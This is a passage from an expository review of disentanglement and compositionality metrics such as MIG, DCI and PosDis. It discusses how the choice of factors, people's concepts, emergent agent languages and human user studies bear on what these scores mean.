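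The round cloud of dots has no edge, so it can contain every combination of x and y, and every combination of a positive distance and an angle. In both descriptions, the factors also move the data in perpendicular directions, which is the paper's other main test. *From Core to Detail* (2026) confirms that polar coordinates meet both this geometric condition and the statistical one. The identifiability theorem for independent factors in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* doesn't cover the cloud, because it allows at most one normally distributed factor. The paper also argues that perpendicular effects are closer to how people distinguish concepts, but this is a philosophical claim, and the polar example shows that more than one familiar list of factors can meet the condition.

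*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) draws the general conclusion that researchers have to choose a coordinate system independently of the data.

### Red, green and blue, or hue, saturation and lightness

Duan and colleagues used colour as an example of a property with two valid descriptions. Colour leads to the same difficulty with three factors, which can be red, green and blue (RGB) or hue, saturation and lightness (HSL). Darkening an orange made of full red and half green means lowering two RGB values but only one HSL value. Adding some blue to the orange changes one RGB value but two HSL values, hue and lightness.

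Suppose a program draws the three RGB amounts independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Let M be the largest and m the smallest. Lightness is L = (M + m)/2, and saturation is S = (M − m)/(1 − |2L − 1|). Hue depends on the order of the three amounts and on where the middle one lies between m and M. Whatever m and M are, the middle amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, so hue is independent of the other two properties. The joint density of those two is

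p(S, L) = 2S × 3(1 − |2L − 1|)²,

a function of S times a function of L, so all three HSL properties are independent of one another.

Statistical independence therefore does not favour either list. A model with one unit each for hue, saturation and lightness would have a PosDis of 0 with RGB labels, because each unit is equally informative about red, green and blue. The people who chose those labels might still find its units easier to use than units that matched red, green and blue perfectly.

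### Defining factors by transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to replace the vague notion of a generative factor with a more precise one, based on the ways the world can change. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue in steps around a colour circle. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the opposite side, so every change can be undone. These changes and all their combinations form a *group*, the mathematical structure that describes symmetries.

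This group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and hue changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every change g in the world has a matching change in the representation.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then making the matching change. In symbols, f(g·w) = g·f(w), where w is the state of the world and f(w) its representation.
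3. The representation splits into parts, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

Each part can have several units. Two units can store horizontal position as a cosine and a sine, as the β-VAE model did with rotation. If vertical position and hue are stored the same way, the six units satisfy the definition perfectly, but with four columns, four rows and four hues their MIG would be 0. The choice of axes within a part doesn't matter either. Higgins and colleagues accept either an RGB or a hue description of colour, and they accept any rotation of the position axes if all movements count as one subgroup.

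So whether a representation counts as disentangled depends on how someone splits the group. The same representation may be disentangled if position is one property but entangled if horizontal and vertical position are two. Some splits don't correspond to human concepts. For example, one subgroup could move the object to the right and advance its hue by the same number of steps, while another changes only hue. Together they produce every combination of horizontal moves and hue changes. The matching representation meets all three conditions, with one part for horizontal position and one for *hue minus horizontal position*, a quantity that nobody uses to describe objects.

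The choice of transformations also determines which of the two descriptions of the dot fits the definition better. If the allowed transformations are horizontal and vertical shifts, x and y fit better. If they are rotations around the centre and stretches away from it, distance and angle fit better (except at the centre itself, which has no angle).

The definition can also rule out a split that people find natural. Pilots describe rotation in terms of pitch, roll and yaw, but the result of turning an object 90 degrees around one axis and then another depends on the order of the turns. Rotations in three dimensions therefore don't split into three independent subgroups, and the definition requires a single part for all of them.

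Higgins and colleagues know that some splits mix position and colour. They assume that the structure of the world determines a natural split, take that split as given and leave finding it to later work. They suggest that an agent could discover useful splits by acting. Gravity, for example, would distinguish vertical from horizontal movement. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) goes further and claims that interaction is necessary. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) develops a measure for cases where the matching changes in the representation are linear, but it also defines disentanglement relative to a given split. Acting in the world may well narrow the choice of split, but it can't guarantee a match with human concepts, since a robot with wheels and a person with hands can take different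 actions.

### Alignment with a particular person

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define concepts in relation to a person. In their account, generative factors cause an image, which a machine turns into units and a person turns into concepts. These concepts are whatever that person can name and considers relevant, and they need not be the generative factors. A colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that helped to produce the image. Few people understand the biological processes that ripen an apple, but nearly everyone can see that it is red. A doctor may need an explanation that includes the concept "intraepithelial", but that explanation would be useless to the patient.

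Marconato and colleagues call the machine's units *aligned* if the person can transfer the names of their concepts to them. Imagine a knob for each concept. The person turns the knob for "size", watches the units and tries to work out which one deserves the name. In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, this puts two demands on the map from concepts to units:

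- **No mixing.** Each unit depends on one concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, forcing the others to change leaves the unit as it was.
- **A simple relation.** The unit rises steadily or falls steadily, on average, as its concept increases.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first demand is equivalent to disentanglement, in the sense of modularity. Alignment is stricter because it adds the second demand. The unit described earlier that holds 32 horizontal positions in jumbled order would meet the first demand and get a perfect MIG score, but it fails the second demand. Alignment is also more lenient than MIG in one way, because it allows several copies of a concept. A model may store temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, since the person can trace both to the same concept.

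A looser version allows blocks of related units. A machine could use distance and angle for an object's position even if the person thinks in terms of x and y, provided that the two units form a block and the person can predict how they respond. The machine in the dot example would meet this standard. But the block has to make sense to the person. Marconato and colleagues think that combining the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would make it much harder to transfer names. They have no formula for which combinations people can follow and leave that to user studies.

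Sometimes a person's concepts also affect one another. Someone who knows that hot metal glows expects its colour to change with its temperature. Suppose a machine has one unit for temperature and another for colour, and both respond correctly to real pieces of metal, but changing the temperature unit leaves the colour unit unchanged. The units' names are accurate when the person only observes them, but misleading when the person changes the temperature unit and expects the colour unit to change as the colour of real metal would.

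Marconato and colleagues recommend testing the two demands of alignment separately. For the first, they suggest the *interventional robustness score*, which measures how much a unit changes when other factors do, though MIG or DCI-ES could also serve. For the second, they suggest changing one concept by various amounts and using a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in the concept produce larger changes in its units. DCI with a linear predictor can test both at once, but it gives too low a score to relations that are monotonic but curved. Marconato and colleagues know of no metric that suits concepts which affect one another.

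The framework is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment in which people transfer names. It also treats a person's concepts as a fixed set of variables that are measurable in principle.

### How much people's concepts differ

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how far people share the concepts behind common words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online platform. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant received one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals, and chose the member of each pair more similar to the target. Every pair appeared twice.

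People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not guessing. Agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent. Marti and colleagues interpret this as an even chance that two people give the same answer, which is doubtful because the lowest average reported for a concept is 33 per cent. If a share p of a large group picks one of two options, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50 per cent. The agreement figure must therefore measure something other than the share of matching answers.

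The main analysis rests on a statistical model, not on this figure. The model grouped participants with similar answers. It favoured few groups, and the researchers set its noise level to match the 88 per cent. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Two randomly chosen people had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of belonging to the same group for animals, depending on the word, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for politicians.

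A second experiment gave similar numbers of variants. This time, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but opinions differed on whether they are graceful. Participants in the first experiment had also guessed how many people out of 100 would share each answer. They typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

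These results show that people associate different things with the same word, but not that they would apply it to different objects. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still pick out the same birds as finches. The number of variants also depends on the questions asked, and some of the disagreement about features may arise because people understand words such as "graceful" differently. Participants repeated their judgements within one session, so the 88 per cent may overstate how stable their views are over weeks. They did not judge size or position, on which people probably agree much more.

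Such differences can strongly affect a score. Suppose two people label the same set of pictures, each calls half of them "graceful", and they agree on 75 per cent of the pictures. A unit that copies the first person's labels exactly carries 1 bit of information about them, but only about 0.19 bits about the second person's. If no other unit carries any information about gracefulness, that property contributes 1 to MIG with the first person's labels and about 0.19 with the second's.

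Marconato and colleagues accept imperfect alignment, arguing that small differences in meaning rarely matter. They cite Marti and colleagues to support the claim that people often communicate successfully without full agreement. But Marti and colleagues measured judgements, not the success of conversations, and they suggest that unnoticed differences may help explain why people talk past each other. How much misalignment is acceptable will depend on the task.

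### Benchmarks built from familiar factors

A good reply to much of this is that people who write a drawing program usually give it settings they can name and control, so a benchmark's factors are likely to be human concepts from the start. Do and Tran argue that independent, informative units need not be interpretable, and that interpretability requires a set of concepts that people have defined in advance. On their definition, a unit is interpretable if its value determines the concept's value and vice versa. If the labels are such concepts, a unit that matches a label also matches what people mean.

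The labelled factors in dSprites are mostly convincing as human concepts. People could probably name a unit that steadily follows size or horizontal position. Position can also be described in polar coordinates, but the Cartesian description is still familiar. A low score may therefore be unfair to a model that learned polar coordinates, while a high score with familiar labels still counts in a model's favour.

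A label can differ from what people see. In dSprites, the rotation labels cover a full turn, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn. Two pictures with different rotation labels may therefore be indistinguishable to a person and to the model. A unit that followed visible orientation would have to give both pictures the same value, and it would score lower as a result.

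### Data without a generator

For photographs and text, nobody has a list of the settings that generated the data. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to formalise the structure of the world beyond toy data with a known generator. Researchers can still ask people to label properties, and these labels are often closer to everyday concepts than a program's settings are, but researchers can't be sure that the list of labelled properties is complete.

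Do and Tran point out that a unit may capture all the information about one labelled factor and none about the others, yet still contain information about something unlabelled. This is unlikely in dSprites, because the labelled factors determine the whole image. But in a photograph of a face, a unit that scores perfectly for "beard" might also respond to the lighting, and the DCI score would not reflect this unless lighting had a label.

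Even when a unit is trained with labels for one concept, it can carry information about another. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment on dSprites in which researchers used fully labelled data to train units to encode shape and size. All the training shapes were at the centre of the picture. The researchers then moved the shapes towards two opposite corners. A classifier that received only the shape and size units could tell the corners apart better than chance, so the units also carried information about position, which is known as *concept leakage*. Someone who relied on the units' names would wrongly conclude that position could not affect a decision based on them.

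Natural properties also tend to occur together, like beards and short hair in men, so Do and Tran suggest isolating the factors and learning them one at a time.

For such data, a high score supports a claim about the people who supplied the labels and the properties they were asked about. Extending the claim to other users requires evidence that they mean the same thing by the words. Marconato and colleagues consider several ways to get suitable labels. Crowd workers are impractical for tasks that need medical expertise, and labels gathered from online sources or language models may omit necessary concepts or combine different meanings. Another option is to train the model on general labels, then adjust it with a few labels from the person who will use it. This works only if the general labels contain most of what is needed to recover that person's concepts. One could also ask the person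 to label only the least aligned concepts, but nobody yet knows how to estimate which ones those are without a full set of that person's labels.

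## PosDis in languages invented by artificial agents

Researchers who study codes invented by artificial agents choose the objects and their properties themselves, so they avoid the labelling problem that photographs pose. However, they are not told what the code means. PosDis is meant to show whether each position in a message has one meaning.

### The referential game

The standard experiment is a *referential game*, based on a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender network sees an object with several attributes and sends a message made of discrete symbols, and a receiver network acts on it. The symbols mean nothing at first, but training rewards the networks when the receiver acts correctly, and over many rounds they settle on a code.

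*Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours* (Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker, 2022) describes several variants of the referential game. In a discriminative game, the receiver picks the sender's object from a set of candidates. In a descriptive game, the object may be missing from the set, and the receiver has to notice. In an object-centric game, the agents may see the same object from different viewpoints. Chaabouni and colleagues had the receiver reconstruct the object rather than pick it from a set, because the choice of candidates can influence which language emerges.

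Peters and colleagues describe communication with people, as well as between agents, as a fundamental goal of the field. Winning the game isn't evidence that agents can communicate with people, since two networks can succeed with a code that no one else can understand. Linguists' definitions of compositionality are also of little help, because researchers can apply them only if they already know the words and the rules for combining them. These definitions also classify a language only as compositional or not, while researchers want to compare degrees of compositionality.

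Chaabouni and colleagues therefore turned to disentanglement. In their example, one symbol means "red" and another means "light" (in weight), and a message can combine them freely. This code resembles a disentangled representation. In a less orderly code, the same two symbols mean "red and light" only when they occur together, and other combinations express each property in other contexts.

### Three ways to score a code

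The usual measure before PosDis was *topographic similarity*, which tests whether similar objects get similar messages:

1. For every pair of objects, count the attributes on which they differ.
2. Count the edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of a symbol) needed to turn one message into the other.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

For the coloured shapes used earlier, a code with one symbol for colour and one for shape scores 1. The scrambled code, which sends colour and "colour XOR shape", has a PosDis of 0.5 but scores −0.5, because changing only the colour changes both symbols, while changing both colour and shape changes only one.

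Topographic similarity does not reveal how a code is built. Chaabouni and colleagues compared it with PosDis and BosDis, which ignores the order of symbols, on three small handwritten languages. The first is the one described earlier:

| Language | Topographic similarity | PosDis | BosDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions for the first attribute, one for the second | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Fixed positions, with some exceptions | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
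| Separate symbols for each attribute, in varying places | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

The last two languages have the same topographic similarity, although a symbol's meaning depends on its position in only one of them. Among languages invented by trained agents, the rank correlation between topographic similarity and PosDis was only 0.08.

### Languages that generalise with a low score

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents to communicate about objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which processes a message one symbol at a time. The researchers usually trained ten pairs per setting and held back a tenth of the attribute combinations for testing. For example, a pair might train on blue triangles and red circles, then be tested on a blue circle. The researchers analysed only the pairs that got more than 99.9 per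 cent of the training objects right.

Success on new combinations depended mainly on the number of possible objects, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The variety of combinations mattered as well as the amount of data. With 10,000 objects in each case, test accuracy was 92.7 per cent when the two attributes had 100 values each. It was 22.8 per cent when they had 200 values each, which meant that the agents saw a smaller share of the combinations.

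PosDis correlated with test accuracy at the 1 per cent significance level in only three of 141 settings, and chance alone would produce one or two. This test is weak, however, because with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level, so the test would usually miss moderate correlations.

The range of scores is better evidence that languages can generalise without a high PosDis score. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols, languages with more than 98 per cent test accuracy had PosDis scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

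A high PosDis may be nearly sufficient for high test accuracy. Of the languages with a PosDis above 0.5, 90 per cent had a test accuracy above 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of those with a BosDis above 0.5 and 11 per cent of those with a topographic similarity above 0.5. But these figures pool all the settings, so they don't separate the effect of PosDis from that of the number of possible objects.

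Denamganaï and colleagues found a less favourable result in their study of visual games. They gave agents a language that was compositional in the PosDis sense, but the listeners still did worse on new combinations of shape and colour than on familiar ones. The small number of combinations may explain the weaker performance. The data set had only five shapes and five colours, and Chaabouni and colleagues had found that agents failed completely on new combinations even with ten values for each of two attributes. Another possible reason, according to Denamganaï and colleagues, is that the agents had no part in developing the language.

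### What the receiver uses

Chaabouni and colleagues examined two languages from the same setting to see how a language can work without a perfect PosDis score. Both had more than 99 per cent test accuracy, but one had a PosDis of 0.70 and the other 0.05. In the higher-scoring language, position 3 mostly encoded the first attribute and position 2 the second. In the lower-scoring one, every position carried about the same amount of information about both attributes.

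The researchers then replaced symbols with symbols from the same position in other messages and checked what the receiver still got right:

| Message | PosDis 0.70: first attribute | PosDis 0.70: second attribute | PosDis 0.05: first attribute | PosDis 0.05: second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Only position 2 intact | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Only position 3 intact | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
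| Only position 1 shuffled | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Only position 2 shuffled | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Only position 3 shuffled | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the higher-scoring language, the receiver needs position 1 for full accuracy, even though that position looks useless by itself. Positions 2 and 3 use only 96 and 98 different symbols for 100 values each, so some symbols are ambiguous, and position 1 helps resolve the ambiguity. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this to ambiguous words in human languages, which people understand from the rest of the phrase. A reader who relied only on positions 2 and 3 would often be right, but would misread about a third of the values of the second attribute.

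The low-scoring language breaks down whichever symbol changes. If one symbol gets corrupted, the receiver cannot recover even one attribute reliably.

### Learning a language from scratch

PosDis correlated much more strongly with how easily a new receiver could learn a language. Chaabouni and colleagues kept senders from successful pairs fixed and trained new receivers on their messages. With the three-symbol messages described above, the rank correlation between PosDis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones and 0.35 for a different type of network. Topographic similarity and BosDis gave nearly the same correlations. With messages of 12 symbols and a vocabulary of 50, PosDis no longer predicted learning speed.

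Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argue that such advantages depend on what the receiver has to do. They designed two languages by hand for objects with two attributes of 31 values each. Messages in the plain language give the two values, while messages in the mixed language give their difference and sum, which wrap around after 31 as the hours on a clock do after 12. An object with the values 5 and 3 gets the message "5, 3" in the plain language and "2, 8" in the mixed one.

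In the mixed language, neither symbol alone gives any information about either attribute, because every sum and every difference is equally common for each attribute value. The language's PosDis is therefore 0. Together, the two symbols determine both values. For example, if the sum is 8 and the difference is 2, the values are (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and (8 − 2)/2 = 3.

Kharitonov and Baroni trained receivers on three tasks, with a fifth of the objects held back for testing. These are the averages over 20 runs for one type of recurrent network, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

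| Receiver's task | Epochs to learn: plain | Epochs to learn: mixed | Test accuracy: plain | Test accuracy: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the two values | 5.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 8% |
| Report their difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 6% | 97% |
| Report another mixture of the two | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% |

The mixed language has the same advantage on the second task as the plain language has on the first. In another experiment, the messages gave a point's coordinates on either an ordinary grid or one rotated by 45 degrees. The receiver had to report the ordinary coordinates, and it learned about equally well from both languages, because a network's last layer can easily undo a rotation.

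Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that the field's interest in compositionality may reflect a human bias, and that researchers should aim directly for properties such as fast learning. That is a reasonable conclusion for networks. But a person who reads messages to find out the listed attributes should find a code with a high PosDis easier to learn.

### Structure that PosDis misses

A code can also follow clear rules and still get a low score. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) calls a code *trivially compositional* if the meaning of a message is just the overlap of the meanings of its parts. For example, "blue circle" is trivially compositional because it refers to whatever is both blue and a circle, but "good cook" is not, since it doesn't mean a good person who cooks.

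The researchers wrote nine codes for objects with a colour and a shape. One was trivially compositional, six followed more complex rules, and two had no system. One of the six had a word for "box" and expressed "circle" as "not box". Another left out whatever the receiver did not need to know, and a third was a version of Kharitonov and Baroni's mixed language. They then scored the codes with seven metrics.

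Like topographic similarity and BosDis, PosDis detected only the simplest of the complex rules, such as negation and symbols whose meaning depends on their position. Only *tree reconstruction error* gave all six codes high scores. It learns a list of numbers for each concept and a rule for combining these lists, then measures how accurately they reproduce the messages.

The result depends on which combining rules the researcher allows. When Korbak and colleagues used a small neural network as the rule, it could reproduce even the unsystematic codes, so they looked compositional too. A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that people can read the code. Most people would quickly learn that "not box" means a circle, but few could read a symbol for "colour number minus shape number" without doing the calculation.

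### Friction and elasticity

In a 2026 preprint, Kaszyński, an independent researcher, applied PosDis to properties that the agents cannot see directly. In simulated videos, a ball slides down a ramp and bounces on the ground. Its friction affects how fast it slides, and its elasticity affects how high it bounces. Each property has five levels, and the ball's colour, the lighting and the starting position vary at random. A fixed, pretrained image model turns the video frames into numbers for the agents.

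In the two-agent version, each sender watches a different ball and sends two symbols, with five possible symbols per position. The receiver decides which ball is more elastic and which has more friction. Five of the 25 combinations of friction and elasticity appear only in the test. During training, Kaszyński replaced the receivers with untrained ones every 40 epochs, which favours languages that are easy to learn.

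PosDis exceeded 0.4 in 43 of the 80 two-agent runs. These runs averaged 79.3 per cent accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 75.9 per cent for the rest. The correlation between PosDis and accuracy across all 80 runs was 0.43, so PosDis accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Senders with a single symbol of 25 possible values cannot separate the properties by position, but they still reached 71.2 per cent accuracy.

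These scores aren't comparable with those of Chaabouni and colleagues, because Kaszyński's PosDis formula has a different denominator.

#### More agents

When four senders split the frames of each video between them, all 80 runs had a PosDis of about 0.999, and average accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent. Kaszyński attributes this to having several agents that each see part of the video, not to the longer message, because a single sender with four symbols reached 87.1 per cent accuracy and a PosDis of only 0.345. But the four senders used two symbols each, or eight in total, so this control message was half as long and cannot rule out message length as the cause.

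Even near-perfect scores did not guarantee high accuracy. In videos of colliding balls, four agents reached a PosDis of 0.904 but an accuracy of 77.7 per cent, because the image model captured too little about the balls' relative mass. In one ramp run where Kaszyński let the image model change during training, PosDis was 0.993 and accuracy 33.7 per cent. With real videos of falling objects, more agents raised PosDis but did not consistently improve accuracy:

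| Agents | PosDis | Runs above 0.4 | Accuracy on both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.294 | 2 of 10 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 0.325 | 3 of 10 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.483 | 9 of 10 | 52.8% |

Another experiment added a third property, damping, and a third message position. On average over 20 runs, each position carried more information about damping, the easiest property to detect, than about friction or elasticity. Kaszyński's formula gives 0.48 for these averages, which is above the threshold of 0.4 even though no position specialises in friction or elasticity.

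#### Setting a position to zero

PosDis measures what a symbol reveals about a property, but a receiver may not use that information. To test this, Kaszyński took one sender with a PosDis of 0.753, kept it fixed and trained receivers on a new question: is ball A's elasticity greater than ball B's friction? They answered correctly for 93.8 per cent of unseen combinations. He then set one position at a time to zero:

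| Position set to zero | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ball A, elasticity | 14.7 points |
| Ball A, friction | 0.4 points |
| Ball B, elasticity | 2.9 points |
| Ball B, friction | 15.2 points |

The drop of 15 points is about as large as it could be. Suppose a receiver knows the level of ball B's friction but nothing about ball A's elasticity. Leaving out ties, the answer is certain if B's friction is at the lowest or highest of the five levels. The better guess is right 75 per cent of the time at the second and fourth levels, and 50 per cent of the time at the middle level. The average over the five levels is 80 per cent, and accuracy fell to about 79.

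The test adds evidence, which a correlation-based score can't provide, that the receivers get elasticity from one position and friction from the other. The preprint's summary describes the result as a drop of about 15 per cent on the targeted property and under 3 per cent on others, but all four figures are for the same question, and the two small drops are for positions that the question isn't about. The result also comes from only one sender, and setting a position to zero gives the receivers an input they never saw in training. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided that problem by swapping in real symbols.

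Kaszyński repeated the test on real videos of objects hanging from springs, where the receiver had to compare their masses. Removing one agent's message lowered performance by 7.8 points, and removing the other's lowered it by 2.1. Because mass was the only property, the drops show which agent the receiver relied on more but can't show whether positions separate properties.

### Human readers

None of these PosDis studies reports an experiment in which people read the messages. Kaszyński states in the checklist that the work involved no human subjects, and Denamganaï and colleagues describe theirs as simulations only. Chaabouni and colleagues write that compositional codes are certainly easier for people to read, but their evidence is their own difficulty analysing highly entangled languages.

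In a test close to what a human reader would do, Kaszyński trained a network to identify a ball's level of elasticity from a single message, written by a sender with a PosDis of 0.92. The network was right 23 per cent of the time on unseen combinations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Kaszyński concludes that the messages encode comparisons between balls rather than the level of a property.

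That is hard to reconcile with his other measurements. He reports that in the runs with a PosDis above 0.4, the first position carried 1.08 units of information about elasticity. If he measured in bits, 1.24 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the level remain, and the best guess from that symbol must be right at least 42 per cent of the time. If he used natural logarithms, the minimum is higher. Either this sender's symbols carried much less information than he reports for those runs, or the network failed to learn what they meant. A table of how often each symbol occurs with each level of elasticity would show which is true, and a person trying to read the messages would need the same table.

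## What studies with human participants found

Computing MIG or DCI doesn't require anyone to look at a unit, so testing whether a high score helps people requires participants. In the most direct comparison, Ross and colleagues scored six small models with both metrics, then measured how well people could operate the same models by hand.

### Matching a target with sliders

In the main task, *interactive reconstruction*, a participant sees two pictures that the same decoder generated from different sets of unit values. One picture is the target. The other has a slider for each unit and changes immediately when the participant moves one. A percentage shows how closely the pictures agree, and the participant has to raise it to 90%. After 30 seconds, the participant may skip to the next target.

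Someone who knows what the sliders do can set them one at a time, for example size and then position. Others can still succeed by moving them back and forth while watching the percentage.

Ross and colleagues used dSprites and a data set of their own, *Sinelines*, in which each example is a curve through 64 points. The curve is the sum of a straight line and a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

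The five factors are the slope and height of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. For each data set, the researchers compared three models with five units each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose units are the true factors.

They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and kept the results of 90 people. The study had two data sets and three tasks, so 15 people did the slider task on each data set. Each of them used all three models in random order, with five targets per model. Three graduate students also tried the tasks while thinking aloud.

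### Scores and success rates

| Data set | Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| | VAE | 0.09 | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | VAE | 0.15 | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

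Both metrics ranked the models in the same order as the participants' success rates and difficulty ratings did. The difference in success between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model was significant on both data sets, even at the strict threshold the researchers used to account for running 435 tests. The VAE's differences from the other two were only marginally significant.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the metrics than it looks. Each data set had only three models, two of them chosen as extremes. Ross and colleagues assumed, citing the disentanglement scores, that the ground-truth model was easier to understand than the autoencoder, and they tested whether their task could detect this difference. If people had done badly with the ground-truth model, the result would have counted against the task rather than MIG.

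The size of a difference in MIG also doesn't match the size of the difference in participants' performance. On dSprites, participants matched 36 more targets per hundred as MIG rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but only 24 more as it rose from 0.09 to 1.00. On Sinelines, the corresponding gains were 29 and 20. A researcher would probably dismiss models with MIG scores of 0.03 and 0.09 as entangled, yet participants matched more than three times as many targets with the model that scored 0.09.

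The think-aloud sessions suggest why. One student found that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally. As in the earlier dot example, diagonal units contribute nothing to MIG when the labels are horizontal and vertical position. But someone who recognises the diagonals can still use them to put the shape anywhere. The student found the sliders for position and size "more predictable" than the rest, although the diagonal movement was confusing and took more trial and error.

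The two VAEs had the same DCI disentanglement, 0.40, but participants rated the one for dSprites much harder to use. The Sinelines VAE had separate units for the line's slope and height, which a student identified quickly, but the units for the wave remained difficult. Ross and colleagues think this difference between units, which an average does not show, may explain the ratings.

Even with perfect scores, participants missed a quarter of the dSprites targets. Some of these failures may have had nothing to do with understanding. Suppose agreement is the number of pixels that are white in both pictures, divided by the number that are white in at least one. If a square of width s is one pixel too far to the side, agreement is

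(s − 1)/(s + 1),

which is below 90 per cent for any square narrower than 19 pixels. A participant could know exactly what each slider did and still run out of time making such small corrections.

The results also depend on how human performance is measured. Ross and colleagues also summed the difference from the target over the whole time a participant spent on it. On dSprites, this total was 56 thousand for the autoencoder, 60 thousand for the VAE and 24 thousand for the ground-truth model, so by this measure the VAE was no easier to control than the autoencoder.

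### A simpler task that favoured the entangled model

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a more conventional test. Participants saw one example and guessed whether a particular unit's value was low, medium or high. They could consult other examples, either sorted into these three groups or arranged as latent traversals. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

On Sinelines, with the sorted examples, people answered correctly 81 per cent of the time for the autoencoder and 65 per cent for the ground-truth model. On dSprites, they answered correctly 75 per cent of the time for the ground-truth model and 61 per cent for the autoencoder. Neither difference met the strict threshold for significance.

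Participants did well on the autoencoder because they could sometimes match the new example by appearance, not because they understood the model. This was possible when its "high" examples looked very similar to one another and so did its "low" ones. One student called this "visual matching", and another saw no need to work out what the units meant.

With the ground-truth model, participants were almost always right about slope but close to chance on phase. Phase is hard to judge because a wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near 2π, although the first counts as low and the second as high. Even a participant who understood phase perfectly would have to guess between the two, so with equal numbers of low, medium and high questions, the best expected accuracy for this unit is about two thirds. Amplitude is also hard to judge when the wave is so slow that it looks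 like part of the line, and frequency is hard to judge when the wave is nearly flat.

The screen layout also affected the results. The traversals showed pictures in a row from left to right. Participants struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position, which changed in the same direction as the row, but made almost no mistakes about its vertical position.

### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. MNIST has labels for the digits but not for properties such as slant or thickness, so they could not compute MIG or DCI. They chose models widely believed to differ in interpretability, tested each with 15 participants, and lowered the required agreement to 75 per cent.

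| Model with five continuous units | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

β-TCVAE, which comes from the same paper as MIG, penalises statistical dependence between units. The version with digit labels also has a separate control for choosing the digit. InfoGAN trains a generator against a second network, and learns a digit control without labels, though an imperfect one.

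Ross and colleagues see these results as evidence that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models easier to understand on real data. β-TCVAE's advantage over the autoencoder supports this, but the VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder on the real data, though it had done much better on both synthetic data sets. Much of the most successful model's advantage also came from the labels. All ten students in the think-aloud sessions on MNIST commented on being able to choose the digit, a concept the researchers had built into the model.

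These students could type a name next to each control. They called the digit control "number", "digit" or "class", and most names for one of the continuous sliders referred to rotation or skew. Students agreed less on names for the units of the unlabelled β-TCVAE, and few named any of the autoencoder's units. Because the students chose the names independently, their agreement is better evidence of a shared concept than a participant's feeling of having understood.

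The figures for the worst models are probably too favourable. Ross and colleagues excluded MNIST participants who matched none of their seven targets, both because some had overlooked the digit control and to remove people who gave up. For the models with ten continuous units, they kept 42 per cent of participants for the autoencoder and 88 per cent for the β-TCVAE with labels. Those participants matched 35 and 71 per cent of targets, respectively. If everyone excluded had matched none, the rates for all participants would be about 15 and 62 per cent.

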